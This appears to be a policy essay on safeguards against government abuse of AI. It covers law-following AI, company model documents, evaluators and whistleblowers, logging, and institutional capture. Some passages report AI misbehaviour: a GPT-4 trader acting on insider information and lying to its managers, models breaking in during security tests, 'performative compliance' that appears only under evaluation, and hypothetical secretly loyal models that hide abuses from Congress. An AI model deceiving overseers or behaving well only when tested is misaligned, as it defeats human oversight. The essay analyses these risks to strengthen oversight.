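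Congress could forbid agencies to use AI that fails a test of whether it follows the law, and courts could invalidate decisions made by an AI henchman, meaning an AI agent that will break the law when ordered to. Engineers might also build chips that run an AI agent only if a public or private body has certified it. But a president who controlled that body could have it certify a henchman. Someone would then have to challenge the certificate in court, so the safeguard would still depend on the courts, whose weakness it is meant to make up for.

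### Which law, and whose reading of it?

Designers of a law-following AI must decide which laws it should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues think that obeying every law might be too burdensome, and that a ban on murder matters more than a ban on jaywalking. Kolt and colleagues add the problem of which country's laws apply. An American model on a server in Ireland might work for a ministry in Hungary, where the justice minister can approve surveillance without a judge. If the model follows Hungarian law, it will treat the minister's approval as sufficient.

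An AI designed to follow the law also needs a way to decide what unclear laws mean. One option is to predict how a court would rule, which leaves the final decision to human judges. The benefit scandals show that the outcome then depends heavily on those judges. The highest Dutch court for such cases long upheld the all-or-nothing recovery of childcare benefits, so a system that predicted its rulings perfectly would have reclaimed the money just as the officials did. In Australia, a system that followed the tribunal rulings of March 2017 would have stopped sending Robodebt bills more than two years before the government did.

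Some rules that bind the executive never come before a court. In the United States, the president can settle what the law means for the executive branch, usually through lawyers in the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government AI to reject the president's interpretation. *Trump v. Slaughter* may have made such a requirement harder to impose. The president's lawyers could argue that if he must be able to dismiss the people who exercise his power, he must also be able to overrule software that exercises it. But the ruling was about officials, and a court might not extend it to software.

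Judges could also become too powerful. If every government AI system followed the latest ruling, one district judge with eccentric views could quickly change how they all behave. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. That would protect against one bad judge, but not against a faction that had appointed most of the judges.

### When a faction has changed the law

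Kolt and colleagues say an advantage of law-following AI is that it can change with society, because legislatures and courts keep the law up to date. But a faction that controls the legislature can also change what the AI does by changing the law. Turkey's government, for example, gave its intelligence service the right to collect data from any entity without a judge's permission. A law-following system at a Turkish phone company would hand over the data, and might do so more reliably than a clerk who had doubts about the request.

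The earlier illustration with officers and an AI model can show how much this matters. In it, an ordinary model refused 10% of abusive orders. Strong checks stopped 60% of the rest, and weak checks stopped 10%. Suppose a law-following model refuses 95% of illegal orders and no legal ones. Suppose also that 90% of abusive orders are illegal under independent courts and an honest legislature, but only 30% are illegal after a faction has rewritten the laws and filled the courts with its allies.

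| Who carries out the order | Success with strong checks | Success with weak checks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI model | 36% | 81% | 45 points |
| Law-following AI model | 6% | 64% | 59 points |

The law-following model is safer than the ordinary model in both conditions, but it prevents about five-sixths of successful abuses where institutions are healthy and only about a fifth where they are weak. On these invented numbers, law-following AI works best alongside good courts and is a poor replacement for them. Institutional decline also adds more successful abuses with the law-following model than with the ordinary one.

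Developers could make the model less dependent on current law, but someone would then have to decide what it obeys. Kolt and colleagues are clear that a well-designed system should not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They are much less sure about laws that are merely unfair, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority with little political influence. If AI systems choose which laws to follow, they may apply the law unequally and in time erode the rule of law.

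International human rights law is one possible fallback, and it might have helped in Hungary, where the European Court of Human Rights had already faulted the surveillance rules. But governments disagree about what human rights treaties require, and few legislators would want a software company to decide for them. A developer could instead have the model follow the law as it stood before the faction took power, but the model would then ignore every legitimate reform voters had approved since, as well as the faction's laws.

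AI could also help to write the laws that it must follow. Kolt and colleagues compare this with regulatory capture, because those subject to a rule would influence its content. If legislators used one company's model to draft and explain their bills, a bias in that model could enter the law and then affect the behaviour of every AI system designed to follow it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

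Anthropic trains its models on a document it calls a constitution, which goes beyond obedience to the law. A passage quoted in the California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks.

The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to consider how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. It adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This directly addresses the problem of captured law, since a model that followed it might refuse to help a president pack a court even if parliament had authorised every step.

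The January text covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Under the text, Claude should, for now, essentially rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. A Korean officer who received an unlawful order could refuse it and warn a lawmaker, but Claude could only refuse.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the company's guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values explicitly covers seizures of power, though harm minimisation and human agency could both apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers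 direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ruled out using the company's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

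On paper, Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement of what is legitimate, while OpenAI starts from what people intend and limits it with boundaries the company sets. Suppose a popular president asks a model for a plan to merge the election commission with the interior ministry. Anthropic's approach could lead to a refusal even if nobody foresaw the request, but the model might also refuse a sensible reform. OpenAI's approach should make refusals easier to predict, but it depends more on whether a boundary covers the case.

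Both companies enforce their own documents. A writer for Lawfare asks where the power to give such a text constitutional authority comes from, and Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic does not name who must approve changes. An AI company can revise its document whenever it likes, whereas amending a national constitution usually takes a large majority or a referendum. A government can also press for changes by threatening the company's contracts. If the company's own leaders are the ones capturing the AI, they can train the model differently without changing the published text.

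Publishing these documents still helps, because employees and customers can compare a model's behaviour with what its maker promised. The differences between companies' documents also help, because they make the models less likely to make the same mistake about the same order. But a government may be able to choose the most obedient model.

### Do the models comply?

There is little published evidence on whether models would refuse to help someone seize power. Most legal tests measure how well AI does legal work, such as finding a relevant statute, rather than whether it obeys the law while doing other tasks. Kolt and colleagues describe testing for legal compliance as a new field, and several existing benchmarks cover narrow subjects such as European data protection law.

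The results so far are discouraging. In an early experiment that Kolt and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to perform better. It often traded on an inside tip, although it had been told that its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then gave them a false reason for the trade. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the break-ins during security tests in 2026 involved much newer models. Those break-ins would probably have been crimes if a person had carried them out knowingly.

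These failures show that capable models can break rules in pursuit of a task, but not that law-following AI is impossible, since developers do not generally build today's models to put the law first. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law during evaluation and stops when oversight weakens. Some models can already recognise safety tests, so a model might score well only because it recognised the test.

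A useful test would put a model in the position of the Korean officers, with a request to clear helicopters through Seoul's airspace and no explanation of their purpose. Evaluators could vary who gave the order, what the law allowed and whether the model had reason to suspect a test. They would also need to test smaller requests, such as drafting a new procedure for appointing judges, because a model might refuse to help with an obvious coup every time and still help with each step by which Turkey's government weakened its courts.

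### Evaluators and dissenters inside AI companies

Outside experts can find problems that a company has missed or wants to hide, including a model's secret loyalty, but only if they can examine the company's models properly. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

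OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redaction is reasonable when a report would reveal a company's trade secrets or teach criminals how to misuse a model. But readers cannot see what a company has removed, so they have to trust the evaluators to object if it removes too much. A short delay could also matter a great deal if the report concerned a model that a government was about to deploy.

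AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who work for a public authority that has a legal right to a bank's records and can punish the bank. The evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended its agreement, the evaluators could complain publicly, but they would need a statute and a court to get back in. Evaluators at a company may also see very little of how a government uses the company's models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require the company to keep no data.

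OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers shows another weakness. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

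The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company needs to control who shares its secrets, even with an evaluator it trusts, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for a good reason. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach the same way if the subject had been less awkward. Whatever OpenAI intended, its remaining staff have seen that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, and some may now say less.

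An independent tribunal could examine the evidence, and whistleblower laws give employees a way to reach one. The California AI law that took effect in January 2026 protects safety staff who report certain dangers to public authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not cover reports to METR, which is neither. The law also defines catastrophic risk largely by deaths and financial damage, so an engineer who discovered that colleagues had trained a model to favour a politician might have no protection.

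Employees have some power while companies still need them. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could pledge individually not to work on certain uses of AI and back the pledge with boycotts. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project helped found in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. A boycott can work even when courts are weak, but it will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

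### Watching how governments use AI

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in the 2022 defence bill. An inventory might show that the tax agency has a fraud-detection model, but not that an official used it to look up an opposition donor. The public version also leaves out national security systems.

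Forethought proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat those logs as federal records. An investigator could then see exactly what an official's aide asked the model to do, and when. Other AI systems could search the logs and report anything suspicious to a court or a congressional committee. This could make government AI easier to supervise than human officials, who rarely write down everything they consider before they act.

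However, the executive would keep the logs. If an agency unlawfully destroys federal records, the head of the National Archives is supposed to ask the attorney general to act. Trump dismissed the head of the Archives in February 2025, and he can dismiss the attorney general too. Immediately sending Congress a copy of each new log would make it much harder to destroy the evidence. But committee members would still have to read what they received, and a majority loyal to the president might choose not to.

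Forethought also wants better protection for whistleblowers in national security, especially those who go to Congress. An intelligence employee must normally take an urgent concern to an inspector general first, and employees have less reason to trust that route since the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025. A law could let them go straight to the intelligence committees instead, but the committees would have to be willing to act.

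A third proposal is to give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. The GAO is harder to capture than an inspector general because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him or her. Its main weakness is that, although it can sue an agency that withholds records, it can't do so if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Much of the AI surveillance that people worry about could fall into that category.

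Congress has enacted only parts of such a system. Apart from the inventories, recent defence acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The policy is a department directive, and Forethought points out that the department could rescind it at any time. An executive order requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would like Congress to refine those requirements and put them into statute. Forethought wrote in 2026 that proper democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force was neither in place nor on track.

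Forethought is more hopeful about what Congress could do next. Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and adding a provision to one of them is easier than passing a separate law. The bill would still need the president's signature or a veto override, but to block a logging requirement he would have to hold up military funding. This gives Congress bargaining power only if it is determined to use it.

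Outsiders can do some of this work without new laws. Forethought suggests that civil society groups track government contracts and orders for AI and file systematic requests for public records. But as with Pegasus, exposure may achieve little until voters change the government.

### AI for judges and legislators

AI might also strengthen the existing checks directly. Caputo argues that courts and Congress have long struggled to oversee expert agencies because they cannot understand enough of what the agencies do. In one recent case, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published 200 pages of explanation to change a single number in an air-quality standard. A judge with a good AI assistant could ask which assumptions the new number depended on and check them against the record in an afternoon.

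To help courts supervise the agencies' own AI, Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on every system it uses to make decisions, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the system enough to alter the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a formal legal process again. Courts would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their AI properly. This would save judges from studying every decision, but whoever set the audit standards would gain a lot of influence. If the president's appointees wrote weak standards, courts might defer to decisions on the basis of meaningless audits.

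Legislators and judges would also need access to good models. Under the 2026 executive order, parts of the executive branch can get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Forethought, so Congress could fall behind the agencies it oversees. Forethought recommends training, custom tools and technical fellowships for lawmakers and judges, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Congress should also avoid relying on the same supplier as the agencies, because a model with a secret loyalty could help an agency hide an abuse and then produce a false report for a congressional committee that nothing was wrong.

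AI for overseers is the safeguard that depends most obviously on courts and legislatures, because it can only make them better at work they are already willing to do. It would help a judge with too few clerks understand a surveillance programme, but only if the judge wanted to understand it and had not already decided to approve it.

### What the next government inherits

A safeguard that works well today could help a later government abuse its power. Peterson (2026) models this danger formally in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. In the model, one government sets the safeguards, agencies adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and then a new leader takes over who, with some probability, wants to weaken democracy.

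In Peterson's model, some actions are clearly lawful, some are clearly unlawful, and many lie in between. An agency that uses AI needs a compliance system that passes some actions and flags others for delay or revision. To satisfy auditors, the system must treat similar cases alike and keep records of its decisions. That consistency and those records also let an insider learn where the boundary between passing and flagging lies.

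Suppose a new president wants the tax agency to investigate charities that support the opposition. In a bureaucracy without AI, his aides would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively. With an AI compliance system, an aide can submit a justification, see why the system flagged it, and submit a revised version. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 versions will pass with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real attempts would not be independent, but an aide who learned from each rejection might succeed sooner.

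Peterson finds that better records and stricter rules help at first, because they deter blatant violations. Once those are rare, making the system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the overall risk, because a dishonest insider can more easily learn how it works. A later government may also find the system hard to remove, even if it wants to. Hungary offers a rough parallel that doesn't involve AI, since ministerial approval of surveillance there outlasted Orbán's government.

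This is a theoretical result, and Peterson does not argue against audits or standard rules. Officials gamed procedures long before AI, and Polish officials may have done so when they applied to use Pegasus. But a judge may become suspicious of the fifth version of the same weak application, while a system that assesses each version separately will not detect the repetition.

Engineers could reduce the danger by having the system keep every rejected version, limit the number of attempts and alert someone outside the agency when an official keeps trying. Who receives the alert matters most, because the official can carry on if it goes to an appointee of the president. An independent court, or a committee on which the opposition has seats, has both a reason to investigate and the power to demand an answer.
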